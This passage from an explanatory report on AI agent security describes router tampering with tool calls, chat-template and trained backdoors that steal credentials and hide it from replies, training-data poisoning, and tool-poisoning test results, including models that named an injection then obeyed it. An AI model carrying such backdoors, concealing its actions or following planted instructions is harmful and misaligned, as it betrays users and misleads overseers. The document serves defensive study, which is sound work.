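Sohail also found that 65 of the 76 servers were on the network of a single company, Cloudflare. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, adds up the squares of the companies' shares. It equals 1 if one company has everything, and competition authorities treat anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated. Here it comes to

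0.855² + 3 × 0.039² + 2 × 0.013² ≈ 0.736

Much of this reflects the choice of sample. The commercial directory Smithery supplied 56 of the 76 servers and hosts all 56 on its own platform. Even so, at least 9 of the other 20 must also have been on Cloudflare's network. The paper dates its measurements to June 2025, and the number of remote servers has grown greatly since. The measurements still show how a single break-in could spread, because an attacker who took over a shared hosting platform might be able to alter the descriptions and responses of many unrelated servers, even if none of their operators had made a mistake.

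### What pinning, provenance and isolation would have stopped

Pinning means installing one exact version of a package and refusing any other until someone approves the change. Provenance is evidence of where a package came from, ideally a signed record linking it to a particular version of the source code and the project's normal build system. Isolation limits which files, credentials and network addresses the program can reach.

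| Case | Pinning | Provenance check | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake crypto-exchange servers | No, they were malicious from the start | Only if the user checked whether the exchange had published them | Yes, if it kept them away from the clipboard and the user's files |
| `postmark-mcp` | Only for users pinned to 1.0.15 or earlier | Yes, if it required Postmark as the publisher | No |
| Microsoft's `agent-framework` | Yes, for users already pinned to 1.26.0 | Unclear, because nobody has explained how the attacker published | Much of the damage |
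| Skills without code | No, if the first version was malicious | No | Some of the damage, depending on what the agent can reach |
| Abandoned reference servers | No | No, the packages are genuine | Some of the damage |
| Flawed Git server | No, and it would delay the fix | No, the package is genuine | Yes, for files outside the allowed directory |

Sources disagree about pinning in the Microsoft case. IT-Administrator writes that lock files, which record the exact versions a project uses, would not have protected anyone. StepSecurity advises developers to pin version 1.26.0. A lock file that already named 1.26.0 would have kept the malicious versions out, but one created or updated during the roughly 39 minutes when those versions were available would not have helped.

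A delay before accepting new versions would have worked just as well there. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, whom Help Net Security quotes on the Microsoft attack, recommends installing from an internal collection of approved versions. If a company's collection had accepted new releases only after a day, PyPI would have removed both malicious versions before anyone at that company could install them. The same delay would not have stopped `postmark-mcp`, which stayed on npm for about a week after the harmful update.

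Provenance checks would probably have caught two similar attacks. In May 2026 an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of another Microsoft package, Durable Task, within 35 minutes. StepSecurity found no matching releases or build records in Microsoft's source code repository, because the attacker had used real publishing credentials and skipped the build system. An attacker also used an established account to publish malicious versions of a memory plugin for OpenClaw. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* reports that these versions lacked the link to the source code that the project's normal releases carried. An installer that required that link would have rejected them. But a provenance check can't catch malicious code that has gone through the normal build, and an attacker who controls a project's automation may be able to send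 code through that build.

Of the three measures, only isolation helps when the package was malicious from the start, which OX's survey suggests is the usual case for hostile servers. Paulsen's other recommendations are also forms of isolation. He advises companies to delete build environments after each job, make credentials expire within an hour and block outgoing connections to addresses that aren't on an approved list. The Microsoft attacker sent stolen data to a public web service that few companies would have had on such a list.

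However, the blind copies from `postmark-mcp` would have got through. The server sent each email to Postmark, as it was supposed to, and Postmark delivered the extra copy. The only outgoing connection from the user's machine was to Postmark, which the email tool had to be able to reach.

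## Can a tool call be changed between the model and the agent?

Many developers send the traffic between an agent and its model through an API router instead of connecting directly to the model's provider. Whoever runs the router can change a tool call after the model has written it, so this attack needs no planted text, poisoned description or malicious package.

Developers use routers because one account gives them models from many companies, often at a lower price, and the router can switch to another provider when one fails. Some use them because they live in places where they can't easily buy access directly. To start using a router, a developer usually only has to replace the provider's web address in the agent's settings with the router's.

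### Two encrypted connections

TLS, the encryption that protects most web traffic, covers one connection between two machines. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a router ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens a separate one to the provider, so it holds every prompt, tool call and tool response in plain text. The router doesn't have to break any encryption, because the developer chose it as the endpoint.

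Suppose the coding assistant uses a router, and the developer asks it to fix a bug that appears on 29 February.

1. The host sends the context to the router, which forwards it to the provider.
2. The model answers with a tool call to open `clock.py`.
3. The router changes the file name to `calendar.py` and passes the answer on.
4. The host finds a real tool and valid arguments, so it opens `calendar.py`.
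5. The host sends the file's contents back through the router along with the conversation so far. The router can change the file name in the conversation back to `clock.py`, so that the model receives its own original call.

The provider's records would show a request for `clock.py` and the laptop's would show a request for `calendar.py`, but nobody normally compares the two. An attacker could change a command or a package name in the same way.

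Better training can make a model less likely to act on planted text, but it doesn't stop a router from changing a correct tool call after the model has written it. If the model refuses a request, the router can add a tool call to the refusal. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, compared the two kinds of attack on five models in a benchmark of simulated agent tasks. Direct prompt injection succeeded 42.6% of the time on average, while changing the model's answer succeeded 89.1% of the time. They note that the two rates aren't directly comparable, because only prompt injection has to get the model to act on planted text.

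They also altered bug fixes so that the code still worked but contained a security flaw. In 60 runs on issues from Django, a popular web framework, the code failed a hidden security check 69.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% without tampering. The ordinary tests passed in only 51.7% of the altered runs, so some of the code that failed the security check must also have failed the ordinary tests, although the paper's introduction suggests otherwise. The result was clearer on APPS, a collection of programming problems, where 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the tests contained the flaw.

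### What 428 routers did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for malicious routers. They bought access to 28 paid routers through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley (2026), who goes through the full paper in the blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, says the researchers ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, executed every tool call that came back and watched what each one did. They also exposed planted credentials to the routers, including kels for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and monitored whether anyone used them.

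| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a tool call to run an attacker's command or install an attacker's package | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 (4.25%) |
| Took money with a planted Ethereum key | 0 | 1 |

One of the two conditional routers behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other changed calls only in sessions that ran commands without asking the user and worked on projects written in Rust or Go. A short test would miss both, so other routers in the sample may have had triggers that the researchers never set off. The count of stolen secrets is also a minimum, because a router that copies a key and keeps it for later leaves no sign.

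These percentages don't apply to routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and it left out enterprise services. Only one paid router in the sample was malicious, which is too few to tell whether paying makes a difference.

Liu and colleagues then tested how a user's traffic can reach people the user never chose. They deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people used 100 million tokens through the key, and the researchers could see traffic from more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They also set up poorly secured decoy routers on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. Other services began sending their customers' traffic through the decoys, which handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions (91%),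 the agent ran commands without asking for approval.

The decoys show that a developer may know little about the route. The developer configures only the first reseller, but that reseller can buy access from another, who may buy it from a third, and each of them can read and change everything that passes through them.

A later study found no such attacks. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no injected content in 3,332 answers to coding and setup questions. This doesn't contradict the earlier result. They chose services with English interfaces that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and their requests contained no secrets and ran no tools. Even if both samples came from the same market, 20 routers would often include no attacker. At the earlier rate of 9 in 428, the chance of that is

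(1 − 9/428)²⁰ ≈ 0.65

The study did find that four of the routers returned tool calls when the request had turned tools off. There were 30 such calls, 24 of them from one service, and all were to a harmless placeholder tool. The official services never did this, and the routers didn't repeat it when the researchers tested them again 11 to 18 days later. Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the routers had added the calls. Five routers also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. They may have added hidden instructions to the requests or just counted tokens differently.

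### Do altered answers change what a coding agent does?

Liu and colleagues had also passed altered tool calls to four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, and none of them checked whether the call matched the model's answer. But a permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the action. In July 2026, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) followed the altered calls through to execution in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

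The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running harmful commands, writing faulty code, stealing private data and attacking the software supply chain. They gave Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode three real bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard benchmark, and recorded normal runs. They then replayed the model's recorded answers through their own router, changing one answer in each run so that any difference from the normal run came from that change. Testing every call on all three tasks gave 1,200 runs for each combination of agent and method.

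The router changed the answer in one of four ways:

- It replaced the whole answer with the malicious call.
- It added the malicious call to the genuine answer.
- It inserted the call and had a model rewrite the explanation to match.
- It generated the answer again while steering the model towards the malicious call. This needs access to the model's token probabilities, which a router that resells a closed model may not have.

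The agents blocked none of the malicious calls, whichever method the router used. Stricter settings made no difference in the ten configurations tested. For example, Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but the restriction is part of the prompt, so the software still carried out a call the model never wrote. Some agents ask a model to review risky calls, but in this setup the review request went through the same router.

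An agent is built to carry out valid tool calls, so the 0% rate isn't very surprising. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves calls one by one, so their result doesn't show how often an attentive developer would catch the change.

The attack reduced the share of the developer's tasks that Claude Code completed by 0.91 percentage points with two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. Three tasks are too few to rank the models, but the small drops suggest that a developer who checks only whether the bug is fixed would often miss the attack.

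### Four remedies

| Remedy | Who has to act | What it costs | What it still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect directly to the provider | The developer | The router's lower prices, single account and access from restricted regions | The provider |
| Check commands locally | The developer or the host's maker | Upkeep of lists, and some harmless calls blocked | The rules or the reviewing model to recognise a harmful call |
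| Have the provider sign its answers | The provider, and the developer, who installs a checking program | One signature per answer, and work on a common standard | The provider, its keys and the checking program |
| Run the router in attested secure hardware | The router's operator, and the developer, who installs a checking program | Special hardware and about 6 milliseconds per request | The hardware's maker, the provider and the audited code |

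A direct connection removes the attack completely because there is no router to change anything. It is the best choice today for developers who can use it, since the last two remedies depend on systems that few developers can get.

A company that runs its own router no longer has to trust an outside operator, but it does have to trust the router's software. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* describes how malicious code got into LiteLLM, a popular open-source router, in March 2026 and gained access to every request and answer on affected systems. Crosley describes a separate LiteLLM flaw that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to an address of their choice. LiteLLM's developers released a fix in August.

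### Checking commands on the developer's machine

An allowlist permits a command only if the web addresses and packages it uses are on an approved list. Liu and colleagues tested one that blocked all 1,000 malicious commands and 1.0% of harmless ones. Fu and colleagues found that an allowlist stopped only 30.8% to 44.1% of their attacks, depending on how the router had changed the answer.

The difference probably comes from the kinds of attack tested. The first set consisted of commands that fetched something from an unlisted address or installed an unlisted package, which an allowlist is designed to catch. The second set included faulty code written straight into a file, with no address or package to check. An attacker who knew about the list got past it every time by placing the malicious file on an approved site, or on the machine beforehand.

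Fu and colleagues also had a separate model review the calls over a direct connection that bypassed the router. Depending on the reviewing model and the method of attack, this stopped 39.1% to 64.4% of the malicious calls. Between 9% and 53% of the calls the reviewers blocked were harmless. Calls that edited an existing file, including 49 of the 400 attacks, never triggered a review.

Wu and colleagues recommend that the application itself reject any call that the request had ruled out. This local check needs no judgement about what is harmful and would have stopped all the placeholder calls in their study, but it would not stop an altered argument in a call to a permitted tool.

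### Answers signed by the provider

A digital signature would let the developer's machine check that a tool call is the one the model wrote. Luo and colleagues built such a system, called sign-c. A gateway next to the model signs the name and arguments of each tool call, in order, together with the reason the model stopped writing. A small program on the developer's machine checks the signature before the agent acts.

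The design has to deal with three complications:

- Honest routers often reorder fields or change the spacing, which would break a signature on the exact text. sign-c therefore converts the tool calls to a standard form before signing them.
- A router could remove the signature and pretend that the provider doesn't sign. The developer's program has to know in advance which providers sign and what their keys are. It can get this directly from the provider, or the developer can install it with the program.
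- A router could change the request and pass on a genuine, signed answer to the wrong question. sign-c includes the request in what the provider signs, and the developer's machine signs the request too.

In tests on new-api, a widely used open-source router, sign-c rejected every altered answer and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to the response time. The researchers ran the signing gateway themselves, so the tests don't show that providers will adopt the method.

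Some providers already sign tool calls for a different purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of technical controls that regulators might require, found signatures at two of the four vendors it examined. These signatures let a provider confirm that its own earlier output is unchanged, but outsiders can't use them to check it. *AEX* (2026), another proposal for signed answers, says the remaining work is to agree on how to find keys, put messages in a standard form and handle answers that arrive piece by piece. It describes these as engineering and standardisation tasks, with no open problems in cryptography.

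A signature doesn't stop a router from copying secrets, so sign-c has an optional layer of encryption that leaves only details such as the model's name readable. Without that encryption, a router could still change the model's explanation before the developer reads it, because sign-c doesn't sign the explanation. A valid signature shows only that the model wrote the call, so a call the model wrote because of a planted bug report would still have a valid signature.

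### Routers in secure hardware

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a remedy that needs no help from the provider. Their router, AEGIS, handles the plain text inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer that its operating system can't read or alter. The operator still manages accounts and billing outside the enclave.

Before sending a prompt, a program on the developer's machine asks the enclave for an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the exact code running inside. The signing key traces back to the hardware's maker. The program sends the prompt only if the code matches the version the developer has approved. The approved code passes messages on unchanged, and only to a fixed set of providers, so it can't hand them to an unknown reseller.

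AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack that Liu and colleagues described, including the theft of secrets. But an attestation only identifies the code, so someone still has to check that the code is safe. The part that handles plain text has 851 lines, which is short enough to audit. When Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of its security rules, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

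The operator can still see each message's length, timing and token count. The design assumes that nobody extracts data from the enclave through physical attacks or by measuring side effects of its computation. The enclave also doesn't translate between providers' formats, a convenience that routers offer.

An operator who makes money by reading customers' traffic has no reason to install AEGIS. An honest operator can use it to prove what the router does, and a company could refuse to use any router that fails the check.

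## Can the model itself be the compromised part?

A provider's signature can prove that a tool call came from the model unchanged, but it doesn't prove that the model is sound. People often confuse three different situations:

- The model's file contains more than the model. It may run code when a program loads it, or add hidden instructions to the context.
- Someone has trained the model to misbehave when a trigger appears.
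- The model is sound, but text in its context can persuade it to act for a stranger.

Indirect prompt injection usually involves an uncompromised model that can be made to follow an attacker's instructions. The GitHub demonstration, for example, worked on Claude 4 Opus as Anthropic had released it.

Tampering is mostly a concern with open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and publish again. Suppose the developer swaps the coding assistant's hosted model for a free one from Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models.

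### Code in a model file

Many older models come as pickle files, which use Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call other functions. Loading a malicious file may therefore run an attacker's commands before the model produces any output, much as starting a hostile local server would.

In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) mention malicious pickle files that their employer, the security company JFrog, reported on public model sites in 2024. Unlike pickle files, safer formats such as safetensors store the weights purely as data, so loading them executes no code. But Haryati and Zychlinski point out that a model can be safe to load and still be malicious to run, because the file format doesn't affect what the model learned in training.

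### A chat template that adds instructions

A chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens a model reads, including the role tags. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that an attacker can download a genuine model, add fewer than ten lines to its template and upload the file again. The attacker doesn't have to train anything or access the victim's machine.

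The added lines check the latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template puts the attacker's instruction at the start of the system prompt; otherwise it produces the same text as the original template. In tests on eighteen models, a hidden instruction to give subtly wrong answers reduced average accuracy from 90% to 15% when the trigger was present, and accuracy barely changed when it was absent.

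Fogel and colleagues also tested two real agent programs. For Browser Use, which operates a web browser, the trigger was the pair of labels that mark the card fields on a checkout page. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. When the developer asked OpenHands, a coding agent, to make an application "production ready", the agent added a link to the attacker's script and didn't mention it in its summary.

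On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, attacks using the altered templates succeeded 61% of the time with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Marking tool responses with delimiters made no measurable difference. This is expected because the attacker's instruction was never in a tool response.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's scanners, which look for malware and unsafe pickle files, raised no warning. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, an application for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out.

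Template tampering should be the easiest kind of model tampering to catch, because a template is readable text. A developer can compare it with the original publisher's version. Many companies change templates for good reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. An attacker can also disguise the added lines from a scanner that looks for known patterns. But Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates among more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, so a site could realistically have someone review every template once and hold back new ones until they have been read.

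### Training a model to wait for a trigger

Changing the weights takes more work and leaves nothing readable behind. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained such a backdoor into two open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters:

1. They had a language model write about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands.
2. They made two copies of each conversation. The clean copy gave a year before 2026 in the system prompt. The poisoned copy gave 2026 and contained one extra command, which uploaded the user's credentials.
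3. They fine-tuned the models on both sets, meaning that they continued the training of an existing model on this narrower data.

The assistant's written reply was the same in both copies, so the models also learned not to mention the upload. When the date was 2026, they made the extra call on at least 99.6% of requests, and none of their replies mentioned it. The original models mentioned the same call in more than 90% of replies when it appeared in their context.

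Ordinary tests miss this because they only measure how a model responds to the prompts they contain. On 18 standard benchmarks, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter models scored on average within 0.6 percentage points of the original. Adding more questions wouldn't help unless some of them gave the year as 2026. A company could have tested such a model thoroughly in 2025, approved it, and been attacked as soon as 2026 began.

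A trigger can also be an ordinary topic. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, used word combinations such as "memory" and "care" in questions to a medical assistant. The agent then looked up what it had stored about the user and hid it in what looked like a search request. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the backdoor activated more than 94% of the time across three model families. Users will say such words without the attacker's help, which makes the backdoor more useful to the attacker but also gives people more chances to notice it.

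### Malice in Agentland

An attacker can get a backdoor into an agent without publishing a malicious model. Companies often train a cheaper agent on recordings of a stronger one carrying out tasks. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to poison this process. They used τ-Bench, in which an agent uses tools to serve simulated customers, and WebArena, in which it performs tasks on websites. An attack succeeded if the agent sent private information to an address the attacker chose.

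| What the attacker poisons | How | Poisoned examples | Success on τ-Bench | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The data | Supplies recordings in which a harmless-looking trigger comes before a call that leaks data | 100 (2.5%) on τ-Bench, 454 (1%) on WebArena | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| The base model | Publishes a backdoored model, which a developer then trains on clean data | 50% and 25% in the attacker's own training | Above 90% | 100% |
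| The environment | Plants instructions in a tool response or web page that the teacher reads | 200 (5%) on τ-Bench, 1,242 (2.3%) on WebArena | 100% | 91.7% |

On τ-Bench, the attack never worked with 40 poisoned examples, worked 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. I wouldn't treat 100 as an exact threshold, because when Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models on the same mix of data, changing only the random seed, the success rate varied from 23% to 99.7%.

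In the environment route, an attacker plants text where the teacher model will read it. The teacher is not compromised, but it follows the planted text and leaks data. The student model is then trained on a recording of the teacher's actions, so the attacker can poison the training without access to the developer's data. On WebArena, other models checked the recordings in two rounds, and enough poisoned ones passed to compromise the student.

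In the environment tests, however, the trigger was the whole planted instruction, and the untrained student already obeyed it 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. The attack made an existing weakness much more reliable, which is less alarming than a secret response to harmless text. Boisvert and colleagues raise this objection themselves and report the comparison.

A developer would have had little reason to be suspicious. In the environment test, poisoned training raised the share of τ-Bench tasks the agent completed from 22.6% to 43.8%. After direct data poisoning, task success was about the same as after clean training.

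The defences did badly:

- Four guardrail models screened the training data. They caught at most 7.8% of the examples from direct poisoning. The best result was 69.3% of the environment-poisoned examples on WebArena, with no false alarms. Even that would have left more than 370 of them, and direct poisoning had begun to have some effect at 225.
- Two guardrail models watched the finished agent after environment poisoning. Attacks still succeeded every time on τ-Bench and at least 84% of the time on WebArena.
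- A method that looks for unusual changes in the weights flagged every attack by a backdoored base model, but also 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena ones. Its calibration data differed from the agent's real work, and a better match might have helped.
- Further training that rewarded completed tasks raised task success from 35.4% to 45.3% and left attack success at about 99.6%. The training tasks never contained the trigger, so the reward had nothing to penalise.

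Boisvert and colleagues used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading hosted models. The agents also had a tool that could send data to an outside address. The researchers note that if an agent has no such tool, an attacker could train it to misuse other tools.

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

An attacker who can't reach a company's fine-tuning data might still add harmful text to its pretraining data, the huge collection of mostly public text from which a model first learns language. People used to think larger models were safer from this, because they train on more text and an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of it.

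In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100.

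The largest model's training data had about 260 billion tokens, and the average poisoned document had 1,680. The poisoned share was therefore

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

Earlier research assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, which here would mean about 155,000 documents of that length. One person could write 250 documents, but few attackers could place 155,000 in a training set.

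These pretraining experiments covered only two simple behaviours, producing gibberish and, in smaller follow-up tests, switching from English to German. Neither involves a tool. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean data weakened the language switch. The results therefore don't show that 250 web pages could make a leading agent steal passwords.

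When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Pallakonda and colleagues found the same for a malicious tool call in 161 training runs, but they needed more poisoned examples. No attack worked reliably with fewer than 750, and success became common only at around 1,000. Boisvert and colleagues needed about 100 for their attack. The number needed seems to stay roughly constant as the clean data grows, but it can differ a lot between behaviours and training methods.

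But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the SilentCall models also made the malicious call without the trigger, which makes a backdoor much easier to find.

### Looking for a backdoor

The most practical check for someone running an agent is to inspect its tool calls, since a backdoor that steals data has to act at some point. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small classifier screens every call and a language model then compares the most suspicious ones with the conversation. On 10,007 calls, it caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, adding an average delay of about half a second. But all the malicious calls contained the same command, so the test didn't measure how well the monitor would recognise others.

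Anyone with the weights can also raise the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. A backdoored model then sometimes makes the malicious call without its trigger. At a temperature of 1.2, the smaller SilentCall model did so in about 1.28% of ordinary conversations. If the samples were independent, 300 of them would reveal at least one such call with probability

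1 − (1 − 0.0128)³⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The tester would still have to recognise the call as malicious. An attacker can also reduce the leakage with further training, which roughly halved it here.

A third method compares the model's weights with those of a clean model trained in the same way. It also detected SilentCall, but users rarely have the training recipe or the computing power to train the clean model. Model-sharing sites are better placed to make this comparison, if publishers give them the recipe.

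Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to recover a backdoor's trigger. A backdoored model tends to repeat pieces of its poisoned training data when prompted with special tokens from its chat template. The scanner searches this text for phrases that draw an unusual amount of the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Microsoft reports good results on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so an agent that adapts its theft to the user's files would probably be harder to catch.

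Triggers based on a topic are also hard for the scanner to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the scanner's sampling idea on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Researchers can also look inside the model. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a team at Inria studied models that switched language after a trigger, and found internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the team already knew the triggers, which a developer with a suspicious download would not, and the features that detected them did not always control the behaviour.

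### Compared with attacks through tools

| Route | What the attacker must control | How long it lasts | How someone could discover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in a model file | A file the victim loads | As long as the file, or anything it installed, stays on the machine | A malware scan, or a rule against unsafe formats |
| Altered chat template | A file the victim loads | As long as anyone uses that template | Comparison with the original |
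| Trained backdoor | The model's training, or enough of its data | As long as anyone uses the weights, and often through further training | Monitoring of tool calls, or tests on the weights |
| Poisoned tool description | A server connected to the agent | Until the user removes the server or the host rejects the description | Reading the description |
| Text in a tool response | Something the agent will read | Usually while the text remains where the agent can fetch it | Reading the response in the agent's records |

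Chu classifies attacks by how long they last, from a single model call to a payload in the weights that may stay dormant indefinitely until triggered. A payload in the weights also leaves less evidence for an investigator. Complete records usually contain the text that caused a prompt injection, but after a backdoor activates, they may show only a normal request, that day's date and a theft.

For most attackers, planted text is still the easier choice. Posting a bug report is free, and the attack can work on whichever model the developer uses. A backdoor has to be trained into a model and is useless until someone adopts that model. But it then works nearly every time, and one popular model could carry it to thousands of agents.

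None of these studies reports a confirmed case of a backdoored agent model in real use. The researchers trained the models themselves and attacked their own test systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis* calls Zhang and Pei's experiment strong evidence of feasibility "but not of prevalence", and the same is true of the others. Few users run the checks that would find a backdoor, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

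## How often do these attacks succeed against current agents?

Published success rates for attacks on agents range from under 1% to over 95%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted as a success and how hard they tried to make the attacks work, so a rate means little unless you know both.

### Eighteen models and twelve ways of running them

Shaikh and Montaruli, two researchers at Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, ran the most detailed recent test of hostile MCP servers in July 2026 and published it that November as *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They tested eleven agent frameworks, plus OpenAI's API with no framework as a baseline. In each of these twelve setups, they ran 18 models through 45 attack scenarios, for a total of 9,720 combinations.

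Each agent had two MCP servers. The legitimate one offered five tools, for handling files and for sending and fetching data over the web. The malicious one supplied the poisoned text, usually in a tool description but sometimes in a schema, an annotation or a tool response. The agent could read a folder containing a planted secret. The user's request was always harmless, and the poisoned text typically tried to make the agent send the secret to an address the researchers controlled.

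Shaikh and Montaruli counted an attack as a success if either of two checks confirmed it. They searched the agent's tool calls for the attacker's address, the secret or a read of the planted file, and they searched the logs of the machine at that address for an incoming request. A malicious call that the model wrote but the framework never carried out counted as a failure.

The attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 combinations that gave a verdict, or 22.9%. The combinations without a verdict ended in errors or weren't supported. The rate would be 22.4% if every error counted as a failed attack and 24.9% if every error counted as a success.

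### How many secrets got out?

| Strongest evidence of success | Runs | Share of successes | Share of all runs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the researchers' machine | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached the machine without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent carried out a suspicious call, but nothing arrived | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

Only 12.1% of the successes were verified leaks, partly because of how the researchers built the test. In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the bottom row, the agent called a tool on the hostile server, but that tool was a dummy that recorded the call and sent nothing. In another 290 runs, the agent only read a planted file, and in the remaining 14 it used a tool that the scenario had forbidden.

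Unlike the dummy in this test, a real attacker's tool would send its operator whatever the agent put in the call. Some of the 1,067 calls might therefore have become leaks, but others may have contained only the attacker's address. The 12.1% is a minimum for this test and doesn't measure how often a successful injection leads to a leak in ordinary use.

### Differences between models

| Model | Attack success rate | Model | Attack success rate |
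|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% | GLM-5 | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Llama 4 Scout | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% | Qwen3-Next-80B | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% | Ministral 3 14B | 34.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.1% | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% | Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% | Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% |
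| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% | Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Claude Fable 5 failed in 2 of 465 runs (0.4%), excluding runs in which the provider's content filter refused the request before the model produced anything. Counting those runs as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but 0.4% is the fairer figure because a blocked request leaks nothing.

Anthropic's newer models did much better than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 failed about twice as often as Mistral Large 2, so a newer model isn't always safer. The test included none of OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

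Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times in 530 runs, citing the poisoned description. In 4 of the 10 runs where an attack on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded, the model identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the malicious call anyway. A host that treated the warning as a refusal would have missed the attack.

### Why most frameworks had the same rate

In nine of the twelve configurations, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. One of the nine was the baseline with no framework, at 25.3%, so the other eight added little or no protection. Shaikh and Montaruli read the frameworks' code and found nothing in any of them that checks tool descriptions before the model reads them.

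Two frameworks had lower attack success rates by accident. One was Pydantic AI, at 16.6%. It refuses to load two tools with the same name, and 14 of the 45 scenarios reused the name of a legitimate tool, so 250 runs stopped before the model had read anything. In the remaining 492 runs, 123 attacks succeeded (25.0%), similar to the rates elsewhere.

AG2's rate was 4.6%, because its code for running tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request. The model still wrote the malicious call, so a developer who connected the tools differently might lose the protection. A third framework, smolagents, had the highest rate at 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, which may bypass safety training that used a more structured format.

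Although the averages were similar, the rate for a typical model varied by about 10 percentage points across the nine configurations, and the rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5. Five frameworks would have failed or dropped a tool when the two servers' tool names clashed, so the researchers merged the tool lists themselves and kept the hostile tool each time. Some real installations of those frameworks may therefore have an accidental protection that the test removed.

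### A simple scanner

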